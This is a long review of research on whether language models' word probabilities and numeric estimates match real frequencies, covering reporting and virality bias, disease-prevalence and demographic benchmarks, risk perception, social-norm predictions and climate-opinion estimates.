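Wagner and Abend argue that a word's probability is not an estimate of an event's probability, and adding reporting bias to their coin example makes the gap easy to see. Say the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and people who see it land write down every head but only half of the tails. For every 100 tosses, the text will report 60 heads and 20 tails. A model that has learned this text perfectly should give these probabilities for heads:

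| Task | Correct probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Continue a typical report of a toss | 0.75 |
| Guess the next toss as accurately as possible | 1 |
| State the chance of heads | 0.6 |

In the first task, the model should match the reports, even where they omit tails. It should give 0.6 only if the reports are complete and honest. For the second task to yield 0.6, the model would have to know the true chance and guess heads only 60% of the time, which would make its guesses worse.

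On this view, some apparent failures are errors of interpretation. Researchers often call a model overconfident if it gives answers a probability of 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. Wagner and Abend argue that a model whose task is to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on that answer, however doubtful it is, so the probability was never supposed to match how often the model is right.

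A model that states the probability outright, as they recommend, can still be wrong, but the error then comes from its knowledge or reasoning, and further training can address it. Getting correct event probabilities from its word probabilities would require a different corpus or training objective. They also suggest that a model could work out an estimate by building an explicit statistical model of the problem.

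The argument changes what the earlier experiments can show. When BERT completes "The person is" with "killed", this is evidence about what BERT tends to write. That matters if someone uses a model to invent stories, patients or survey respondents, because these will have the same skew. The completion is weak evidence that BERT would overestimate the murder rate, and Shwartz and Choi say that the scores don't represent frequency or probability.

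The objection applies less to some designs than to others. A prompt about what colour "most" bananas are is close to a question about the world, so an answer of "green" is harder to excuse as faithful copying. Comparing models on identical prompts can also show whether size or training changes the result, even if no single probability should be called a belief. The log probability of a whole sentence is harder to interpret, because it depends on both how plausible the event is and how familiar the wording is. The results from Michaelov and colleagues and from Lepori and colleagues both suggest this.

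### Asking models for the figures

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare models' estimates with real statistics. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used ten sources on the American population, most of them official, including the census bureau's annual survey, health surveys and FBI arrest figures. They wrote 169 tasks on topics such as diabetes, drug use, income and crime, and asked the questions in two ways.

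In one version, the model answered a question about a person, such as whether someone aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". If "yes" got 0.01 and "no" got 0.03, with the rest on other words, they took 25% as the model's estimate. In the other version, they asked the model to choose the probability from ranges such as 0–5%. A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data, and a score of 0 meant they were no better than an uninformed guess.

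| | Read from "yes" and "no" | Asked outright |
|---|---|---|
| Groups defined by one characteristic | 22 | 41 |
| Groups defined by two to five characteristics | 17 | 33 |

These are the best average scores among the open models. Models scored roughly twice as well on the same statistics when the researchers asked for them directly, as Wagner and Abend would predict. Asking whether one particular teenager has used marijuana calls for a guess, and the best guess is the more likely answer.

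Even so, 41 out of 100 is a poor score. On a selection of the harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models but worse than a simple rule that scored 46. The rule started with the correct national average, but used it for every group, whatever the differences between them. GPT-4.1 scored 0 on 11 of the tasks, and scored 0 on all 11 again when it had access to web search.

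The models did best on arrests, the census survey, degrees and occupations. Official websites provide the detailed figures for three of these four, which is consistent with models learning from stated statistics. But when Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the tables, they found no connection between how predictable a question's wording was to the model and the scores.

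For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose figures that nobody was likely to have published. They built 178 statistics from an American health survey, job advertisements and a database of company funding, many of them for random combinations of characteristics. One is the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. The model had to assign probabilities to a range of possible values, and the researchers compared its central estimate with one based on a few randomly chosen people, jobs or companies.

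On the whole, a model's estimate was worth about five such observations. This table shows how often o4-mini came closer to the truth than a random sample did:

| Subject | Against 5 observations (%) | Against 30 observations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74 | 38 |
| Company funding | 51 | 51 |
| Salaries | 37 | 9 |

The estimates were still informative. Combining o4-mini's estimate with five observations was more accurate than using the five observations alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects. A model's confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy in health, but not reliably in the other two subjects. Changing the prompt or allowing more reasoning made little difference.

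All the models tended to overestimate. Virality bias could explain the overestimates of company funding, because a start-up that raises a billion dollars gets far more coverage than one that raises a hundred thousand, but some funding estimates were much too low. The models also overestimated salaries and health measurements, where heavy coverage of extreme cases is a less obvious cause.

Neither benchmark measured how often texts mention the subjects of its questions, so the errors could come from skewed text, missing figures or poor arithmetic. Researchers could separate these causes by testing models on pairs of events with the same true frequency but very different amounts of coverage. If models consistently gave higher estimates for the event with more coverage, skewed mentions would be the most likely cause. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate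 better.

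## Do models misjudge how common diseases and dangers are?

Health agencies count cases of disease as well as deaths, so researchers can check models against both. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared what a training corpus mentions, how models score sentences, and the prevalence of diseases in the United States. However, it examined which groups get a disease more often, not which diseases are more common.

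### Which groups models link with a disease

Chen and colleagues studied The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text built for training language models. They listed keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders, and counted how often a disease and a group appeared within 250 tokens of each other. They looked for official prevalence figures for all 89 diseases but found usable data for only 15, from a national health survey.

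To test the models, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients" and "[disease] patients are usually [group]". They filled in each disease and group, recorded each model's score for every sentence, and averaged the ten scores for each disease and group. They used these averages to rank the groups for every disease, separately for each model.

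They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of items in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated rankings. Five racial groups make ten pairs. For arthritis, the ranking from Llama 3 70B agrees with the survey on three pairs and disagrees on seven, so τ is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4.

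Two model families, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile. Their rankings were unrelated to real prevalence at every size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The rankings were usually somewhat closer to the counts from The Pile, especially for gender, but Chen and colleagues call the agreement on the top-ranked racial group "generally poor". The larger models matched the corpus's gender counts less closely than the smaller ones.

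Models trained on other data, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, did no better. Their scores against real prevalence ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. The best score was for gender. The survey covers only men and women, so a score of 0.33 means the model correctly identified which had the higher rate for 10 of the 15 diseases. A model that always ranked men first would have got nine right.

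Post-training generally changed the results little. For race in English, the original Llama 2 70B scored −0.17, and three post-trained versions and one with extra training on medical text scored between −0.17 and −0.14. When post-training did change the rankings, it didn't necessarily improve them. With Chinese sentences, the original model ranked men first for 88 of the 89 diseases, while the chat version ranked non-binary people first for 88.

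These results make it doubtful that the scores measure beliefs about diseases at all. Every version of Llama 3 ranked Asian patients first for all 89 diseases when the sentences were in English, and Black patients first for all 89 when they were in French. Disease rates don't depend on the language of the sentence, so the scores probably reflect how readily a model produces a group's name in that wording. Chen and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the differences between languages.

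### Rates and totals

The comparison between The Pile and the survey has a separate flaw. The survey gives the rate of a disease within each group, but the corpus counts are totals, and a large group can have a large total even if its rate is low. This matters a great deal for diabetes. The last column below combines the survey's rates with the census shares in *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) to estimate each group's share of American patients:

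| Group | Cases per 10,000 people | Mentions near "diabetes" in The Pile | Share of these mentions (%) | Approximate share of patients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 129,358 | 48 | 50 |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 24,370 | 9 | 25 |
| Black | 1,310 | 73,293 | 27 | 16 |
| Asian | 1,140 | 28,723 | 11 | 7 |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 13,062 | 5 | 2 |

Ranking the groups by rate nearly reverses their order by mentions (τ = −0.8), while ranking them by number of patients gives much the same order as the mentions (τ = 0.6). The Pile is therefore less distorted than it appears in the published comparison, though it still overrepresents Black patients by a factor of 1.7 and underrepresents Hispanic patients by a factor of nearly 3. These figures are rough because the keywords "white" and "black" also match phrases such as "white blood cells" and "black shoes". Chen and colleagues tried software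 that distinguishes these uses, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

The models' rankings don't have this excuse, since most of the templates are about rates.

### The patients that models invent

Hansen and colleagues counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens modeled on the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. Only 8% of the mentions had a racial term within 50 words. Of those terms, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the population, and 38% referred to white people, who make up 58%. A study of another corpus, The Pile, found that white people were the most mentioned group for 87 of 89 diseases. The two studies used different corpora, diseases, keywords and distances between words, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

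One explanation Hansen and colleagues offer for the many Black terms is that writers treat white as the default and mention a patient's race mainly when the patient is not white. This is reporting bias, as with green bananas, and it would occur even if nobody shared or linked to the pages.

They also compared the corpus with patients GPT-4 had invented for a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues, which asked the model to write cases of the same 18 diseases. For most of the diseases, both the corpus and GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients, and GPT-4 did so more strongly, particularly for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. But for tuberculosis, GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients while the corpus underrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a few passages, or connect a group with a disease through a third subject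 such as poverty. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two models that reason before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 cases of each disease, for a total of 36,000. The researchers subtracted each group's real share of American patients from its share of the invented ones:

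| Model | Median excess of Black patients (percentage points) | Diseases with a racial group more than 20 points off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 16 of 18 |

The figures suggest that reasoning alone doesn't remove the problem. They don't show that it has grown, because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used different prompts.

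Some of the distortion may come from the task. A model that describes the most likely patient each time will produce a lopsided set of 1,000 patients even if it has learned the right proportions, much as GPT-4o gave lopsided answers in Jang and colleagues' test. The gender results fit this explanation, since both models consistently exaggerated the majority.

It doesn't fit hypertension, which o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both associated too strongly with Black patients. Chen and colleagues put the prevalence of hypertension at 32% among Black adults and 24% among white adults. But white Americans outnumber Black Americans nearly five to one, so there are between three and four white patients with hypertension for every Black one. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of its cases and found that it noted which groups a disease was "more prevalent in" without citing figures.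 A model that reasons this way and then makes the patient Black has confused a group's high rate of disease with a large share of all patients. This is a base-rate error, and a corpus with proportionate mentions might not prevent it.

### A model trained on hospital notes

If a model's associations came straight from its corpus, they should at least skew in the same direction as the corpus. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested this on a model trained on notes from a Boston hospital. The audit concerns patients' conduct, not their diseases. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "white male", and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested".

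Of 32 statistically significant differences in the model's word probabilities between a group and white men, 21 were in the opposite direction to the differences in the notes. For example, "requested" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 4.5 times in white patients', yet the model gave the word a lower probability when the patient was Black. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

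The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If the model and the notes were unrelated, about half of the differences would run in opposite directions, and 21 of 32 is not far enough from half to rule out chance. The proportion was higher for Black patients, at 12 of 15, but most of those words appear twice, once for men and once for women, with the same count from the notes. One contradiction involves "agitated", which was almost equally common in the notes of Black and white patients (4.6 and 4.4 per 10,000). The samples also look small. All the rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests that Soetan counted only about 2,100 tokens of their notes. The paper's tables list only 17 of the 32 significant differences.

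The counts also may not reflect what the model could learn from the notes. Soetan sorted the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, but if a note doesn't mention the patient's race, the model can't connect its wording with that race. The model also started as BERT, which had already been trained on other text. The audit is therefore better evidence that simple word counts can fail to predict a model's associations than that those associations had no source in its training text.

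### Mentions of the diseases themselves

All of these studies measure which people a text or a model associates with a disease or a kind of conduct. A model could get all of those associations wrong and still correctly rank diabetes as more common than kidney failure. The studies also don't show that popularity skewed the text, because none of them recorded links, shares or copies.

Chen and colleagues' counts do allow a rough comparison of the diseases themselves, although they didn't make one. This table adds each condition's mentions near words for men to those near words for women, and averages the survey's rates for the two:

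| Condition | Mentions in The Pile | Cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 493,598 | 305 |
| Hypertension | 501,536 | 2,570 |
| Mental illness | 966,537 | 2,265 |
| Deafness | 51,062 | 1,540 |

Heart attacks get almost as many mentions as hypertension, which is more than eight times as common. Mental illness gets about 19 times as many mentions as deafness but is only 1.5 times as common. Sudden or much-discussed conditions seem to be overrepresented relative to less noticeable ones, by factors of roughly 8 and 13 in these two pairs. These factors are far smaller than those for plane crashes or terrorism, and they depend on the keywords. A passage that mentions both a man and a woman may also count twice. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models how common each disease was, so the effect of this skew on the models is unknown.

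### What people think kills people

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, had people estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, including diseases, accidents and natural hazards. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for some causes, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, than for others that killed about as many people. The estimates didn't improve when people were told about the likely sources of error and asked to avoid them.

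The psychologists suspected that news coverage had distorted people's estimates. A local newspaper ran 9.6 times as many reports of homicide as of suicide, although suicide was more common. It never reported diabetes or breast cancer as a cause of death. The study became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

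Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, found that this story has less support than its fame suggests. Lichtenstein and colleagues had never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death differently from undramatic ones. Pachur did so, using their data and two later studies from Germany and Switzerland that had also measured media coverage. He ranked each cause from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Subtracting the rank by deaths from each of the other two shows how far coverage and estimates place a cause above or below its actual rank.

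Across the three studies, coverage moved dramatic causes up by 0.26 relative to undramatic ones, or about ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates the gap was only 0.03, or about one place, and the data were roughly seven times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. The original American data showed the expected bias, but the German and Swiss data didn't, and neither did most of the eight other datasets, which recorded estimates but not coverage.

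The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor of their estimates. Pachur suggests that people consider where an example comes from, and discount the news when they judge how common something is. The three main studies were small, with 45 to 85 people in each. Comparing ranks can also hide some errors. If someone believes that homicide kills 100,000 people a year instead of 20,000, its place in the list may hardly change.

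This offers little reassurance about language models. Most people know somebody who has had a stroke and nobody who has died in a tornado, so they have some evidence about these dangers that no editor selected. A language model lacks this personal experience, and the diaries and forum posts that might substitute for it include only what people chose to write down. However, a model may have been trained on the official death tables many times over, and few people have read them that often.

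### How to give the test to a language model

No published study appears to have given the 41 causes to a language model and compared its errors with coverage. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and much of it could follow Pachur's method.

The researchers would need a model with a public training corpus. For each cause of death, they would collect the official number of deaths in a stated country and year, the number of documents in the corpus that report a real death from that cause, and the number that state how many people it kills. They would then ask the model for the annual number of deaths, many times and in several wordings. They would also have it invent a thousand death certificates, to test how often each cause appears in its writing as well as the estimates it gives when asked.

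They could then fit this equation:

log(estimate) = a + b × log(actual deaths) + c × log(reports) + d × log(pages stating the figure)

The exponent c measures how much the number of reports affects the estimate when actual deaths are held fixed. If c is 0, reports have no effect. If c is 0.25, a cause with 100 times as many reports as another equally deadly one will get an estimate about three times as high, since 100 to the power of 0.25 is about 3.2.

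The equation needs to include actual deaths, because without them a model could seem to be influenced by news coverage when it isn't. Suppose a model has learned nothing from the news but pulls all its estimates towards the middle, as Lichtenstein and colleagues' volunteers did. It might put 50 tornado deaths at 300, and 700,000 heart disease deaths at 400,000. Because the news also overrepresents rare causes, these errors would seem to mirror coverage. With actual deaths included, b would fall below 1 to account for the pull towards the middle, and c would stay near 0.

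If the deadliest causes in the list also had the most reports, the equation couldn't separate the effect of deaths from the effect of coverage. The list should include pairs like homicide and suicide in the 1970s, which had similar numbers of deaths but very different coverage. It should also include figures that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as deaths by state and age group, because a model that recalls the national table will get c = 0 however skewed its corpus is.

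Even a clearly positive c would have other possible explanations. Causes with many reports may also be easier to picture, or may get more attention in films. Only an experiment that changed the training text could show that the reports themselves were responsible.

### Planted examples are a different test

Several benchmarks claim to measure the availability heuristic in language models. One of them, *CogBias* (2026), a collection of tests for cognitive biases, defines the heuristic much as psychologists do, with plane crashes and homicides as the standard examples of overestimated hazards. But as evidence of something similar in models, it cites a study in which examples placed in the prompt had a disproportionate influence on the output.

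A benchmark of this kind might have a model estimate the risk of flying before and after it reads a vivid account of a crash, and measure bias as the difference between the two answers. But the same training shaped both answers, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever the corpus contributed. If the true risk is 1 in 10 million and a model answers 1 in 100,000 both times, it passes the test while overestimating the risk 100-fold. A model whose first answer is accurate could still fail if reading the account changes its second answer substantially.

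Planted examples test how a model handles text it is given, not what frequencies it learned in training. They are still worth studying because chatbots often read news articles before they answer.

### Crime and other dangers

The closest work on dangers is about crime. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) compares seven models' safety ratings for neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles with local crime rates. The models were overcautious about Chicago's South and West Sides, and this remained true when the researchers replaced the violent-crime rate with another measure. The study also pairs neighbourhoods with similar violent-crime rates but different proportions of Black residents to test whether race affects the ratings.

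News coverage could be one cause of the excess caution, because shootings in these parts of Chicago often make national news. Racial stereotypes could produce the same pattern without extra coverage, and crime rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. There is tentative evidence that what models have read about particular places matters. The researchers measured how well each model could tell real neighbourhood names from invented ones, and this ability correlated with how the names shifted its ratings, at −0.71 in Chicago and −0.75 in Los Angeles. With only seven models, chance could explain correlations of that size. Adding the number of news stories about crime in each neighbourhood to the analysis, alongside its crime rate, would test the effect of coverage directly.

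There seem to be no similar studies of accidents and natural disasters, but one broader test covers facts about the world that people tend to get wrong. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that campaigns against such misconceptions, built its *Artificial Worldview Benchmark* to find out whether chatbots share them. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, describes 365 multiple-choice questions on global issues, each asked in 108 wordings. According to *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching page from the school WAB, the chatbots did far better than people at the start of 2025 but still had some misconceptions.

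The wording of the prompt could change the answer. In a question about the share of the world's waste that North America generates, the options were about 14%, 28% and 42%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct 14% when it had to explain its answer in three steps, but 42% when it had to write the answer as text for a museum poster that would attract visitors. A single example proves little, but this error is what we would expect if a model has learned that text meant to attract attention contains more striking numbers. Researchers could test this by asking for the same statistic in a table, a news headline and an advertisement.

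### What "rare" and "common" mean

A model that has the right figure can still mislead people by replacing it with a word such as "rare" or "common", or by misinterpreting such words when others use them. Drug leaflets in the European Union are supposed to use these words according to a fixed scale. Vanderbilt Health gives the European Commission's definitions, in which a rare side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people, an uncommon one up to 1 in 100, and a common one up to 1 in 10. Ordinary readers interpret the words very differently.

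Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots from early 2025 to put numbers on ten such terms. The public's readings in this table come from a review that pooled earlier studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*:

| Word | European scale (%) | Public's average (%) | Models' average (%) | Range across models (%) |
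|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.6–6.0 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1 | 17.6 | 11.8 | 9.5–15.0 |
| Common | 1–10 | 58.7 | 36.2 | 16.5–65.5 |

For all three words, the models' average lies between the official scale and what the public takes the word to mean. Suppose a side effect affects 1 patient in 2,000 and the leaflet correctly calls it rare. A patient who asks a chatbot what "rare" means and is told about 4% will overestimate the risk 80-fold.

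This error is about what words mean, not how often any disease occurs, and it can be explained without viral text. Far more people use "rare" loosely than use it on the Commission's scale, so a model that has learned ordinary usage will misread the leaflet. The problem also occurs outside medicine. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* describes a study that found people and AI systems frequently understand words for probability differently.

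When the researchers didn't require a number, ChatGPT-4o gave none in 94% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. All four chatbots were less likely to give one when the condition was severe or the question sounded anxious. When the researchers did require one, anxious wording or a severe condition changed the number given for the same word in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word.

Researchers who test models for virality bias should ask for numbers instead of words. If a model calls deaths from lightning "rare" and deaths from falls "common", researchers can't tell whether it has the proportions right.

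## Do models misjudge what people are like and what they normally do?

People are more likely to write about an argument on a bus than about an uneventful ride. If a model's estimates reflect how often things appear in its training text, it should therefore overestimate how common conflict, dishonesty and foolish behaviour are. This is harder to check than estimates of deaths or diseases, because nobody keeps a register of everyday events such as arguments on buses. Researchers have instead compared models with census data, people's choices in experiments, and people's expectations of one another, though those expectations can also be wrong.

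One early comparison shows no consistent gloom. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average amount of 36 behaviours, and their paper also lists the averages that people gave in an earlier psychology study. This table shows some of the items that involve misconduct:

| | GPT-4's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 67 | 33 |
| Times a person swears in a day | 80 | 9 |
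| Middle-school pupils who suffer bullying (%) | 28 | 18 |
| Lies a person tells in a week | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Times a person cheats on a partner in a lifetime | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| People who drive drunk (%) | 1.4 | 11.3 |

GPT-4 gave much higher figures than people did for cheating and swearing, and a much lower one for drunk driving. Neither column is a measured base rate, so the table can't show whether GPT-4 or people were closer to the truth.

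### How onlookers react to bad behaviour

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a harsher view. It tests what models expect to happen after somebody breaks a social rule. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. They come from Social-Chem-101, an older collection built largely from online forums where people describe conflicts and ask for advice.

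The researchers recruited 871 raters, who judged three situations each. For each situation, the raters predicted what the wrongdoer's family and close friends, acquaintances and strangers would do, and also what they should do. These questions ask about the descriptive and the injunctive norm for onlookers. The options were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally, confront them physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise or celebrate. The raters expected a good deal of restraint:

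| Onlooker | Do nothing (%) | Confront, verbally or physically (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 22 | 35 |
| Acquaintances and coworkers | 38 | 12.5 |
| Strangers | 60 | 8 |

Rai and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models. They report that all six predicted sanctions in cases where people expected inaction. The open models overpredicted gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what onlookers should do, rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The commercial models and one open model did shift towards inaction when the onlooker was a stranger.

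The models also expected harsher feelings than people did. Open models overpredicted onlookers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%, and commercial models overpredicted contempt by up to 18%. People thought onlookers would sometimes feel shame or guilt themselves, especially over a relative's behaviour. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions people expected family and close friends to feel, compared with 4–11% in the models' answers.

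Not every model was harsher on every measure. For strangers' hostile emotions, the paper gives each model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) and recall (the share of real cases it found). Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of predicted cases to those people reported. Llama 4 Scout predicted 39% more cases than people reported (0.96/0.69), while Claude predicted 9% fewer (0.73/0.80). Claude also rated the violations as less wrong than people did, while the open models rated them as more wrong.

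Rai and colleagues conclude that models get worse at predicting behaviour as the onlooker becomes more distant. Their main evidence is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For predictions of whether onlookers would impose a sanction, it fell from about 0.8 for close ties to 0.48 for strangers (a later passage gives 0.69 for close ties). But F1 tends to fall whenever the thing to be predicted becomes rarer. If a share p of cases involve a sanction, a rule that always predicts one will score

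F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This rule scores 0.88 for close ties, where p is 0.78, and 0.57 for strangers, where p is 0.40, a fall of about the same size. These values of p are approximate because praise also counts as no sanction and the researchers scored models against the majority of raters. The direct comparison of how often people and models chose each reaction is better evidence of the bias than the falling score.

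NormReact measures people's expectations, so how real onlookers behave is also uncertain. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others punish misbehaviour. If the raters did so here, the models exaggerated expectations of punishment that were already too high.

### Where the extra punishment could come from

Rai and colleagues leave open where the bias comes from. They suggest that training corpora may contain more moral outrage than everyday restraint, that post-training may reward decisive answers, and that safety policies may push models towards open condemnation.

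Skewed text is a plausible cause, since people seldom write about an onlooker who does nothing. It could also explain why gossip stood out. A forum post about a coworker's bad behaviour is itself a form of gossip, so nearly every violation described in this kind of text comes with some. That would happen even if no post went viral, so it is primarily reporting bias. Virality bias would contribute only if the angriest threads also gained extra copies, links or replies. Nobody has counted how often onlookers in a training corpus do nothing.

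Post-training is an equally plausible explanation, because all six models had gone through it. Researchers could test this by asking an open model such as OLMo the same questions at successive stages of its training. If the bias appeared only in the finished assistant, the corpus would be very unlikely to be its main source.

The list of options may also have contributed. Five of the eight are sanctions and only one is inaction, so a model that picked at random would choose a sanction 62.5% of the time. If a model agreed with people about strangers in 70% of cases and picked at random in the other 30%, its rate of "do nothing" would fall from 60% to about 46%, even without any belief that the world is punitive. But random answers would not favour gossip over the other options, so they can't explain the largest error. Rai and colleagues did not vary the wording of their prompt, but they expect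 the results to hold because the answers changed systematically with the onlooker's relationship to the wrongdoer.

Finally, the situations come from posts that somebody thought worth writing. People and models judged the same situations, so this selection alone would not make them disagree. But a model may have read the original threads, or thousands like them, and may predict how forum users would react, while the raters may have pictured their own neighbours. The raters also judged only 73% of the 450 situations morally wrong, so a model that treated all of them as wrongdoing would expect more punishment. Repeating the comparison with situations taken from diaries, or from a random sample of people's days, would show how much the source matters.

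### What people think others think

A study of climate opinion gives a more favourable picture of models' social knowledge. It draws on a survey in which nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and estimated how many of their compatriots would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% were.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict the guesses for each country. In one version the prompt gave only the country's name, and in another it added the share of people who were really willing. The table shows how far the models' predictions were from the survey results, in percentage points:

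| Model | Country name only | With real willingness added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The lowest errors, near 5 points, therefore depended on real survey figures. Given the same information, two ordinary statistical models did as well as Claude, with errors of 4.7 and 4.8 points.

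An error of 7.6 points from the country's name alone is also no better than guessing the worldwide average for every country. That guess would miss by roughly 7 points, an estimate based on one of those statistical models, which explained 59% of the variation between countries and still missed by 4.8 points. So from the names, Claude and Llama got the general level about right but apparently drew on little knowledge of how countries differ.

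The level itself is ambiguous evidence, because the question is about how willing people think others are, and people underestimate this. A model could answer about 43% either by correctly predicting that underestimate or by reproducing the public's pessimism, in which case it would also put actual willingness at 43%. The prompts covered only perceived support, so the answers don't show which happened. If news and online argument make climate action look less popular than it is, virality bias could have improved the score.

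Once GPT-4o mini and Gemini had the real figures, they overestimated how accurately people would guess their compatriots' willingness. With all the available information, they predicted average gaps of 15 and 14 points between actual and perceived willingness, but the real gap was 29.

Memorization of the survey is unlikely to explain the better results, though Powdthavee and Geiger can't rule it out. Based on the models' stated training cut-off dates, all except GPT-4o mini could have been trained on the published survey. But the national gaps appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website, and swapping country names in the prompt hardly changed the errors. All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. This is consistent with the unequal representation of countries in web text, a separate problem from virality.

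### Women who are younger on the page

For age, the American census provides a proper outside standard. It has shown no clear age difference between working men and women since 2009. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared online images and text with the census in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*.

Women looked younger than men in every collection of images the researchers examined, about 1.4 million pictures and video stills in all. Among celebrities whose birth dates are public, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The census doesn't publish age by both sex and occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year checked, but Google Images showed the men as older.

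Language models show the same association between being male and being older. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-2 associated 3,495 kinds of people, from interns to chairmen of the board, with men and with old age. The two measures correlated at 0.87, and eight other models showed a similar pattern. The correlation describes associations between words, so it can't be converted into years of age.

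In a June 2024 experiment with ChatGPT, researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. For the same occupation, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT rated the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, especially if they were men.

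Popularity may have contributed, because famous people fill a disproportionate share of the web and famous women tend to be young. But fame can't be the only cause, because a broader sample of faces from across the web, with ages estimated by software, also showed a gap of 5.1 years. The link with high-status occupations was real but very weak, with correlations of around 0.1. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that the entertainment industry's habits may spread to other fields, and that it may matter that most contributors to sites such as Reddit are men.

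In a randomised experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of an occupation before estimating the average age of its members. Those who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than a comparison group that had searched for things like apples and guitars. A skewed sample can evidently shift people's estimates of a fact, but showing the same for language models requires training experiments.

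### Models that expect too much good sense

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models overestimate human judgement. Virality bias should have the opposite effect, because viral text is full of people who gamble away their savings or fall for obvious frauds.

Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems in which people chose between gambles. A typical problem might offer $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The second option has the higher expected value (0.5 × $100 = $50), but many people prefer the certain $40. Liu and colleagues compared people's choices with the choices models predicted they would make, and compared both with the rule of always taking the higher expected value.

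People's choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and GPT-4 Turbo's at 0.93, but their correlations with people's actual choices were only 0.61 and 0.64. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

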